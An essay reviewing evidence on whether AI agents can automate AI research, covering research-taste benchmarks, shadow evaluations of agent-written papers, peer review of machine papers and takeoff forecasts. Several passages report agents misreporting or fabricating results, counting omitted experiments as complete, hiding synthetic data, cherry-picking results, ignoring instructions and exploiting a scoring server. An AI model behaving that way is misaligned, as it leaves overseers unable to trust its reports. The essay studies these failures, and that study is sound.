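An agent can write dozens of possible experiments in the time it takes to run one, so its success depends heavily on which ones it runs. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a language model, called the preference model, to make this choice. Their research agent worked on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one chip for each. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate changes to its best solution so far. The preference model compared the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the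 agent ran only the winner.

The scores below are on a scale where 1 matches the best published result at the time the benchmark came out.

| How the agent chose among candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning about the plans, the code and earlier results | 0.711 |
| By also running small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running every candidate in full, with only the winner's time counted | 0.748 |

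Both versions of the preference model reached the random chooser's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24, equivalent to having 1.6 times as much compute. This gain came from the same fairly small open model that wrote the candidates. Pilot experiments slowed the agent at first but captured about 70% of the fairly small gain available from always picking the candidate with the best immediate score. To improve further, an agent that already chooses well among its ideas needs better ideas, or needs to spend longer on those that don't raise its score immediately.

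Foster and colleagues asked for comparisons because they had found language models unreliable at predicting an experiment's actual score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this kind of prediction on 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it around October 2030. This improvement is much slower than the recent rise in the compute multiplier, so better forecasting probably explains only part of that rise.

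An agent also needs a strategy for when its best idea stops producing improvements. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam et al., 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each could run 100 experiments per attempt, so they differed mainly in how they decided what to try next. One of the simplest, Autoresearch, keeps a change only if it improves the score. Its average improvement was 0.192, almost the same as the 0.193 of The AI Scientist v2, which explores a branching tree of ideas and keeps a journal of what it has learned. The agent with the most theoretically principled tree search came last.

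Autoresearch did well on tasks where small changes often helped but got stuck where they rarely did. Agents that kept several lines of work open did better on those harder tasks. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that starts out like Autoresearch and explores more widely once progress stalls. It beat all six original agents, though they designed it after seeing where those agents failed. Across the original agents, success correlated with early improvement and with moving far from the starting code in a few consistent directions, but not with the variety of solutions tried, the tokens used or the time spent. These correlations don't show what caused success. An early improvement, for example, may simply mean that the agent had a good idea.

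### How a forecast turns taste into speed

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI progress and gives research taste a central role. In its early stage, AI takes over coding, which makes experiments easier to implement, but the company developing the AI soon runs short of compute for them. From then on, the pace of progress depends largely on how quickly AI's taste improves, first to the level of the best human researcher and then beyond it.

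The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments a company can run, so doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and someone better than 99.9% of researchers has a taste of 3.7. As AI systems improve, they replace human researchers with lower taste, and the company's overall taste is the average of everyone still choosing experiments.

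Better taste leads to more efficient software, which supports AI with still better taste, but new ideas also get harder to find. Suppose doubling software efficiency makes AI's taste 1.5 times as good. The next doubling will arrive sooner than the last one did if it takes 1.4 times as much research effort, but later if it takes 1.6 times as much.

Suppose taste grows in proportion to Sᵐ, where S is software efficiency, and the effort needed for each further percentage gain in S grows in proportion to Sᵝ. With everything else fixed, the growth rate of S is then proportional to Sᵐ⁻ᵝ. If m is greater than β, progress keeps accelerating even with no extra chips or coding, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity.

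In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a longer account of the same forecast, 38% of simulations met this condition. In the median case, if taste alone were improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. Growth in compute and better coding could still have contributed to progress.

These results depend heavily on a guess about how fast taste improves, which the forecasters based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills. The scale is also questionable at the top. By simple extrapolation, an AI three times as far above the median as that 99.9th-percentile researcher would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste. The model includes limits that reduce such figures, but no researcher that good has ever been observed. Averaging may also understate the contribution of the best researchers,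 who often set the direction for everyone else.

TasteVal provides a measurement to replace the guess. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model, using parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had chosen in August 2026. With that trend, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described a revised version of the model, also in August 2026.

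Jaffe and Sherburn rightly call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that taste improves as fast in research at leading companies as it does in research that runs on one chip. It also assumes that models get better at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, as fast as they get better at choosing experiments. If they don't, a model could become excellent at choosing experiments but still apply that skill to unimportant problems.

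The forecasters have since moved their dates earlier for another reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main new evidence was METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, which covers research as a whole rather than taste alone.

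### Whether models can learn taste

Anthropic suggests that taste "might be just another AI capability", which models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. It also acknowledges that a great researcher's judgement might not come from more compute and data, and might need a new kind of model. The TasteVal trend supports the first view, especially if companies haven't yet trained models directly for this skill, which Jaffe and Sherburn think is possible.

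Some forecasters doubt that taste is a separate skill. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not distinguish it from software engineering. On this view, choosing a research direction may be like choosing how to fix a bug, only on a larger scale, and models will become able to do it as they learn to handle longer tasks.

The main objection is that research decisions, unlike most code, are slow and expensive to check, so models get little feedback to learn from. In a comment on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one reader argued that taste is a set of rules of thumb, learned from experiments, about which further experiments will be informative, rather than a general ability that rises with intelligence. On this view, reading every textbook would give a model a head start, but the rules become less reliable as research moves into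 unfamiliar territory, so the model would have to keep learning from new experiments. *You can't skip exploration* similarly treats research output as depending on how many experiments people run, how well they choose them, and how much they learn from each.

Kokotajlo replies that an AI company could learn from all its deployed agents at once. A human researcher sees the results of perhaps a few thousand experiments in a career, while thousands of agents could produce that many in a day if the experiments were small. So many results would make up for a good deal of inefficiency in how models learn.

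The cost depends on the size of the experiments. Running 10,000 practice experiments, each using 100 chips for a day, would cost $60 million at the $2.50 per chip-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use in their accounts. A leading company could afford that, but not 10,000 full-scale training runs. Some choices of problem also take years to prove right or wrong, whatever the budget.

A lot depends on whether taste learned from small experiments carries over to large ones, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026) tests whether models agree with experts about which AI safety proposals are better. In a discussion of the benchmark, one of its authors said that models would probably be much stronger already if training on one such hard-to-check task transferred very well to others, but that taste might generalise more in future. Human researchers manage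 with very few large experiments, after years of small ones and a lot of advice from colleagues. Models may do the same, but they would need to learn more from each large experiment than their current training usually requires.

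## Open-ended research projects: where agents have failed

Most of the tests so far gave agents a score to raise, and even TasteVal supplies the problem and the score. Researchers often start with only a question and have to work out what evidence would answer it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced "shadow evaluations" to test agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They find a good paper that isn't public yet, give an agent the paper's main research question, and ask the paper's own authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

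### Two questions, six days each

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data and becomes less accurate, without warning, when new data differ from its examples. The task there was to design an alarm that works without access to the right answers and goes off when accuracy drops, but not when changes in the data are harmless.

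The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for renting chips, and full web access. It could hand work to copies of itself and get reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a copy that saw only the finished paper. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they did not steer the research.

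The personality paper scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the TabPFN paper scored 1, a "strong reject".

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. One grader was also interested in the finding that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. But neither agent made much progress on its main question.

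### What went wrong

Both agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs. For the personality paper, the agent picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", and trained the model on text typical of each. It measured each trait mainly by counting words associated with it, so a high score might only mean the model had learned the vocabulary. For the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a handful of warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

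The agents had been warned about these problems. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the copy of the model that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance, and many of its criticisms matched those the human graders made later. A researcher told that the traits look hand-picked might switch to a standard set and rerun the experiments, but the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. By the end, the reviewing copy was criticizing "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". The personality agent did run some stronger experiments that a reviewer had asked for, and one of them overturned the paper's main claim, but it did not respond with a new design. Both agents also weighted fatal and minor criticisms about equally, and relied on the one outside tool that had given their early drafts favorable reviews.

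The agents were also bad at abandoning dead ends. The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then used its remaining time, more than 100 hours, to write and defend a paper about why the task couldn't be done. The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but dropped two after five hours because the first looked promising. Either agent could have asked a fresh copy, with no memory of the failed work, to start again, but they rarely did. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made this worse, since the agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer.

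Neither agent spent half of its model credits, though both could check their balance at any time and their instructions encouraged them to use the credits. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour, because they learned from text about people, who work much more slowly.

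Over several days, the agents also stopped following some of their instructions. They acknowledged the rules on how long to explore, then ignored them. One never used its credit for the best reviewing tool. Both final papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without reviewing it. An agent on a long project has to keep condensing its record of earlier work to fit the model's limited working memory, and instructions can get lost when it does.

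To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. They give no author's score for this run, but they found nearly all the same failures, including experiments too small to support a conclusion and no new contribution. The budget problem was the opposite of the earlier one, as the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing its best candidate or writing the paper. It improved on Opus 4.8 in one way, by finding and using a data set that had changed naturally, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

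### Machine-written papers in peer review

A more familiar test is to submit an agent's paper to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote it. Two systems have had well-known successes. The Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, did better by getting a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology, though people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to the reviewers.

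Kirgis and colleagues think such acceptances are weak evidence, partly because peer review is erratic. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Standards also differ a lot between venues. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the March 2026 *Nature* paper on the AI Scientist, reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The AI Scientist's one acceptance in three submissions is therefore no better than the workshop's average, though three papers are too few to draw firm conclusions.

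Developers can also choose which papers to submit and which results to report. If each machine-written paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one success. Publishing every paper avoids this problem. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated system for AI research, released all 166 papers from the system's first public run and collected 282 expert reviews covering 140 of them. It describes the papers as "occasionally strong". It also used an automated reviewer to score papers from six earlier systems. The systems' average scores ranged from 2.3 to 4.1 out of 10, and none of their papers reached the acceptance mark of 6.

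Even a careful reviewer may miss problems that don't appear in the manuscript. *The more you automate, the less you see* examined the second version of the AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory. Both tended to create artificial data sets without mentioning them in their papers, or to drop some of their data. They also chose which experiments to report after seeing how well each did on the final test, which makes results look better than they are. Reviewers need to read the code and logs to find these problems, and they seldom have time.

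### How much two rejections prove

Shadow evaluations avoid some of these problems, but they take experts days to grade, so Kirgis and colleagues could evaluate only two papers. Their collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. An agent with that chance on each paper would fail both about half the time, so we can infer little from two rejections about how often agents would succeed. The low scores and detailed logs are better evidence than the number of rejections, since neither paper was close to acceptance.

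The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, both of which may have affected their judgement. The graders who had written the personality paper commented that the agent "basically misses the point of our paper", but marked this as something to leave out of a real review. An ordinary reviewer wouldn't have held that against the agent. But concluding that something is impossible after a few failed attempts is a mistake whoever makes it, and the AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers raised many of the same objections. That reviewer rejected every paper, though, so it's hard to know whether it would have recognised a good one.

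In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, core team members Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that they don't expect gains on easily checked tasks to lead to explosive progress. They acknowledge that this view could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and released much of the raw material.

The scaffold is harder to rule out as a cause. A bug in OpenClaw forced the agent to restart fourteen times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other, each time with only a short summary, though the two runs failed in much the same ways. In the team's survey before the experiment, three of the twelve collaborators said a better scaffold could fix a failure of this sort, and eight said it might. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of *Nature*'s report on the study, mentions an expert who thinks tighter controls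 on the agent would solve some of the problems. This seems right for page limits and budgets, which a few lines of code could enforce. Tighter controls might also help with dead ends, since the agent Zou and colleagues built did better by exploring more widely once progress stalled, though it had a score it could use to detect the stall.

### Newer models

These models are all out of date. Kirgis and colleagues plan more runs with Opus 5 and Fable 5, but apparently had not published any by early December 2026.

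The closest substitute is *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from October. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions each follow-up had to meet to succeed. The fifteen projects are mainly in physics, chemistry and scientific machine learning. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. It had no time limit, and the team relaunched it up to five times if it stopped too early.

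None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the honesty checks, most often because the paper didn't match its code or gave numbers that contradicted the records. But the newest models did much better than Opus 4.8.

| Model | Papers that passed every honesty check (out of 15) | Share of the other conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% |
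| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% |

The result was zero partly because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. If meeting 90% of the scientists' conditions for success were enough, four of GPT-6 Astra's fifteen papers would pass that part of the test, and none of Opus 4.8's would. GPT-6 Astra was also the automated judge, and may have marked its own papers more leniently.

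All fifteen of Opus 4.8's papers failed at least one of Lee and colleagues' honesty checks, while Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting by the same model in the shadow evaluations. The results differ partly because Lee and colleagues count any mismatch, whereas Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to deceive. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five made-up or misreported results before they reached the final draft.

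Agents repeated the older bad habits. Lee and colleagues read 64 runs closely. In 58, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work, and in 34 it noticed that it had missed a requirement but carried on anyway. Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of the program that launched its experiments, then checked its progress against that program's list and counted 41 out of 41 complete. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed its efficiency target and done worse on all three new materials, but wrote the paper anyway.

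Studies outside AI have reached similar conclusions. In *Real science is harder than benchmarks* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which Kirgis and colleagues cite as concurrent work, experts compared agents' papers in the natural sciences with published originals. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026), which shares a contributor with that study, gave three problems to agents working alone and then to people using AI as an assistant. The agents mostly failed, while the people produced modest but usable results on all three. On one problem, about why some patients don't respond to treatment, a system called Kosmos tested its predictions on two nearly identical data sets as if they were independent.

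Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 5 was that it was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

### Originality or a reliable check

Over the same months, AI settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. The computer scientist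 Scott Aaronson (November 2026) discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

AI can do this but can't write an acceptable conference paper. One possible explanation is that mathematics has a reliable check. The question is fixed, and a proof either works or doesn't. The VP ≠ VNP proofs also have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The TabPFN agent had no comparable way to find out that a few failed signals didn't show the task was impossible.

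Several details of the shadow evaluations fit this explanation. Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The personality paper got its highest mark for originality, 3 out of 4. In the study by Gulluoglu and colleagues, an agent working alone matched the human expert on only one problem, predicting the properties of drug molecules, and the instructions for that problem named the score to use. Anthropic's weak-to-strong project also had a score, and its agents came up with methods that beat the human baseline.

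Mathematics also provides some direct evidence that models can find unexpected things. By July 2026, the Fable model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

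But a proof checker only partly explains these results. Lean can check a finished argument, or a finished step in one, but it can't identify which half-formed ideas are worth pursuing, so whoever found these proofs had to make some of those choices without a score. It is also unclear from the published successes how many open problems the models tried and failed to solve. This matters less than it does for conference papers, because a proof is correct however many attempts failed before it, whereas an acceptance after many rejections may just be luck. But without a count of the failures, the proofs are a poor guide to how reliably a model would solve the next problem.

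There is also evidence that agents lack originality even when they have a measurable goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which recent models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. However, the test covered only one technique, and each attempt was much more expensive to check than a line of algebra.

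Choosing a question seems to be harder still. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but low on novelty. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), hundreds of agents spent twelve weeks writing and reviewing studies. They reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but had few new ideas.

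"Originality" covers several skills. Agents are fairly good at proposing a sensible first hypothesis, but worse at finding another after the first one fails and at choosing a question that matters. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become fixed on an idea. In the two shadow evaluations, the lack of a reliable check looks like the bigger problem, because the agents had reasonable ideas and then tested them badly. A better check would help less with choosing questions. The lack of one also doesn't explain the carelessness that Lee and colleagues found. Of their 135 papers, 128 came with missing or inadequate files or records, although the agents had a list of what to supply.

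If a reliable check is the main thing missing, AI reviewers might eventually provide one. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer able to judge research accurately could drive fast progress, because developers could train models to satisfy it. Their reviewers correctly rejected two bad papers, but nobody knows whether they would have accepted the human authors' versions. Training would also reward models for exploiting the reviewer's mistakes, much as the weak-to-strong agents exploited their scoring server.

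## The case that full automation is much harder than it looks

Some sceptics expect agents to go on misjudging evidence and clinging to dead ends for years, because avoiding these mistakes takes skills that models have had little chance to practise. The fullest version of this argument comes from Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance. Applied to AI research, it has four premises:

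1. AI research is a bundle of many different skills.
2. Those skills come from practice.
3. Much of the data a model would need for that practice is tacit, scattered or doesn't exist yet.
4. A model that learns faster from data still learns nothing where there is no data.

Reed has drawn two different conclusions from this reasoning. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research and doubts only that superintelligence in every field would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI systems confined to a data centre might keep raising their test scores without getting much better at curing Alzheimer's or managing a large company. In remarks for Transformer's article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed went further and said that the need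 for data would slow AI's mastery of AI research itself.

Of Reed's claims, only the one about AI research would delay a software intelligence explosion. If Reed is right only about other fields, AI could become extremely good at improving AI before it was much use for anything else.

### More than code and experiments

Transformer's list of the skills involved includes writing clean code, designing experiments, having research taste, coordinating dozens of research agendas, tuning the pipelines that generate training data, and running clusters the size of small cities. It also includes chipmaking, which a software explosion doesn't require.

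Tests of the more senior skills are rare. Toner and colleagues rank research skills from engineering, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. TasteVal has since covered part of coming up with ideas, and a benchmark called FrontierML covers a small part of strategy, deciding how to spend a budget. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in the newsletter *Import AI* in November 2026 that FrontierML gives an agent $10, $50 or $200 for each of 21 machine-learning tasks and lets it decide what data and computing time to buy.

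With $200 per task, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the average score by 58.8 points and a human researcher raised it by 66.1. With $10, the model raised it by 45.4 points and the human by 56. The model used the extra money well, but with $200 it did only slightly better than the human did with $10. Dividing a company's chips among rival teams is a different sort of problem, because team leaders have reasons to oversell their projects and a project may take a year to show results.

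AI research therefore requires several distinct skills, and current tests give only limited coverage of the highest-level ones. This matters for full automation because a model that lacks even one necessary skill still needs people for that part of the work.

### One patch at a time

Reed thinks models get good at whatever they have a chance to practise, instead of accumulating a single general intelligence. For example, a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when it was nowhere near able to work as a lawyer.

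Developers now teach many skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in an artificial environment and learns from automatic scores. Reed cites Mechanize, a start-up that builds these environments and says one engineer typically spends a week on an environment that fixes one failure seen in a leading model. Reed argues that if practice at a few tasks made models better at everything, AI companies would have shown this by now.

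Building good environments also requires experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, gave Transformer the example of training models to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Designing the tasks takes skilled attackers, he said, and there are "only so many" to hire.

Benchmark scores can rise even when models have practiced only a narrow set of tasks. Nathan Lambert used to lead post-training (everything after pretraining) for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, April 2025), he writes that AI companies pay up to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to popular tests. He therefore sees a steep rise on a benchmark mainly as a sign that companies decided to work on it.

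The patching may be getting faster, though. At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments, far more than he could have built himself. McIntyre's warning that haste produces "slop" applies here too, and nobody outside the company knows how good those environments were.

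Some research habits also seem to carry over to unfamiliar problems. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes SciResearch-Eval, a test from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which an agent measures a material's thermal properties using a simulator, without knowing that the simulator may leave out some of the physics. When physics was missing, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 still gave reliable estimates with realistic error ranges at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models managed this only at their highest reasoning setting, and older models not at all. Perhaps developers had trained the best models on something similar, but it seems unlikely that they had trained them specifically to handle faulty heat-conduction simulators.

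### Where the data would come from

Reed argues that models depend heavily on records of people at work. Reed guesses that if the Internet had never existed, reaching today's level of coding ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Programmers happened to leave behind vast amounts of code, which is the work itself, but for most jobs the available text only describes the work or gives advice about it. Reed compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

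AI research is in between. Its code, experiment logs and results are already text, but a published paper rarely records abandoned experiments or why a manager took chips from a team. Transformer notes that much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and that some of it depends on studies nobody has run.

Some evidence suggests that this knowledge is hard to acquire. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who says that Google DeepMind and Meta have at times fallen behind Chinese developers despite spending more. Patel attributes this to talent, which suggests that money and published papers are not enough. But the talented people learned these skills through the ordinary work of training models, mostly within a few years.

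Tom Davidson replied to Ege Erdil that AI companies can record their own research, which also counts against Reed's argument. Toner and colleagues think these companies have a substantial advantage in collecting such data, and could conceivably automate all of their research while still lacking the data to do much in other industries. Reed concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that Anthropic clearly benefits from being its own customer for coding.

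Anthropic has already used such records in its test of research judgement. It drew the test's decision points from logs of its researchers' sessions with Claude, which showed what the researcher knew, what they did next and how it turned out. A company could also train on material like this. The logs are much better for decisions that play out in an hour than for those that take a year. A company that makes ten big bets a year, and needs a year to see how each turns out, would have about a hundred examples after a decade, most of them about technology that nobody uses any more.

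Reed's example of slow data collection is TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Even if every employee wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, Reed expects that recording would take months before training could start, the first attempt would fail, and learning how to use this new kind of data would take more time. Small delays like these could add several years to an AI takeoff. This is a good argument about chip factories, but it is less convincing about AI research, where most of the work already happens on computers the company controls and a model can run an experiment itself and see the result.

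### Faster learning and no data

People who expect a fast takeoff usually answer that models could learn from much less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so more efficient learning is clearly possible. Davidson told Transformer that automated researchers would probably quickly find out how to achieve it. If a system could master AI research and then rapidly pick up law, Pokémon and drug discovery, Davidson would take this as a sign that it had a general method of learning. A few real examples might then be enough to confirm that the method worked in other areas.

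Reed replies that a thousand times zero is zero. That applies only where there is no data, and AI research has some. A model that learned a thousand times as efficiently as a current model could get as much from the hundred big bets as the current model would get from 100,000. For the argument to work for AI research, Reed would have to show that some necessary skill leaves no usable record and that a model couldn't practise it. The best candidate is inventing a new paradigm, a fundamentally different way to build or train models. Reed told Transformer that automated researchers would probably be especially bad at this.

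The argument is stronger for the rest of the economy. Simulated practice could replace real data only if the simulation were accurate, and a company that lacks the data can't easily check that. Reed also borrows a point from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal their preferences only by choosing, so in some cases the information about what they will buy doesn't exist until somebody offers the product, and no simulator could recover it, however intelligent.

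A system might instead be deployed with little knowledge and learn on the job. Reed doubts that AI researchers could develop a good method for this without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But they could hold back some digital tasks, such as unfamiliar games or programming languages, and see which method learned them fastest. That would be a reasonable start, but it wouldn't show whether the method also worked on a factory floor.

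### Lambert's brakes

Lambert's doubts come more from the experience of training models. The April 2025 post was a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI eventually makes AI research more than a hundred times as fast. Lambert thought the scenario assumed that coding and inefficient use of chips are the main things slowing research. In practice, researchers look through data, build up intuitions and start large training runs on a hunch. While training a model called Tülu 3, for example, Lambert's team found, without a score to guide them, that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's maths and reasoning.

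A reader who thinks a software explosion is likely replied in the comments that *AI 2027* agrees research is messy and allows time for AI to learn the messy parts. It assumes that AI that can do all the coding would make research about five times as fast. Building AI that beats the best researchers at everything, including hunches about data, would then take about one year instead of the five that people would need without that help. The reader estimated a threefold speed-up, which makes it 20 months. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the speed-up and the amount of work left after coding.

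In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert says that recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop in which models build better models, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. Instead of an explosion, Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to AI development but friction at every stage makes progress look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve.

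Full automation is hard partly because agents are good at raising a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting there without making the model worse at other things. A model's measured accuracy can also improve without users finding it more productive. Lambert recalls that AutoML, a set of techniques for automatically choosing a model's design and settings, was heavily hyped from 2017 to 2022 but never changed researchers' jobs. AutoML is a weak guide to current agents, though, because it searched through options people had specified, while an agent can rewrite the whole program.

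Lambert also expects each extra agent to add less than the one before. Copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and somebody has to find useful work for each agent. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 good tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem.

The remaining friction is political. Research leaders decide who gets chips, and Lambert doubts they would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth to use as they like. The small optimisations that agents currently make cost less than $1 million a day. Lambert admits that this friction isn't large. It is also the easiest to remove, since a company could change its mind, and would have good reason to if AI-run projects got better results from the same chips. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much compute goes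 to experiments designed mainly by AI, which would show how far leaders trust its judgement.

Even with these brakes, a lot could change. Lambert expects AI to take over engineering and then basic model research, and thinks it could soon be able to replace most remote workers. The 2025 post also predicted that progress wouldn't obviously accelerate. METR's more recent estimate for Anthropic counts against that prediction, but a speed-up that later levels off would still fit lossy self-improvement.

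### Whether research needs rare insights

Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Like Anthropic, Clark thinks most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks, and that many other experiments are variations on earlier ones. Paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appear years apart. Clark thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, because it could still improve itself through routine work, though more slowly.

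Anthropic adds that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time choosing directions, now a single-digit percentage of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. Each researcher would then steer far more work.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support, since METR credited most of the gain to shallow or moderate ideas. But incremental work isn't always easy to automate. Lambert's last 1% to 3% is incremental, and so is working out why a huge training run has gone wrong, which may take someone who has seen several others go wrong. The rare ideas may also matter out of proportion to their number, since there might have been much less to scale up without the transformer.

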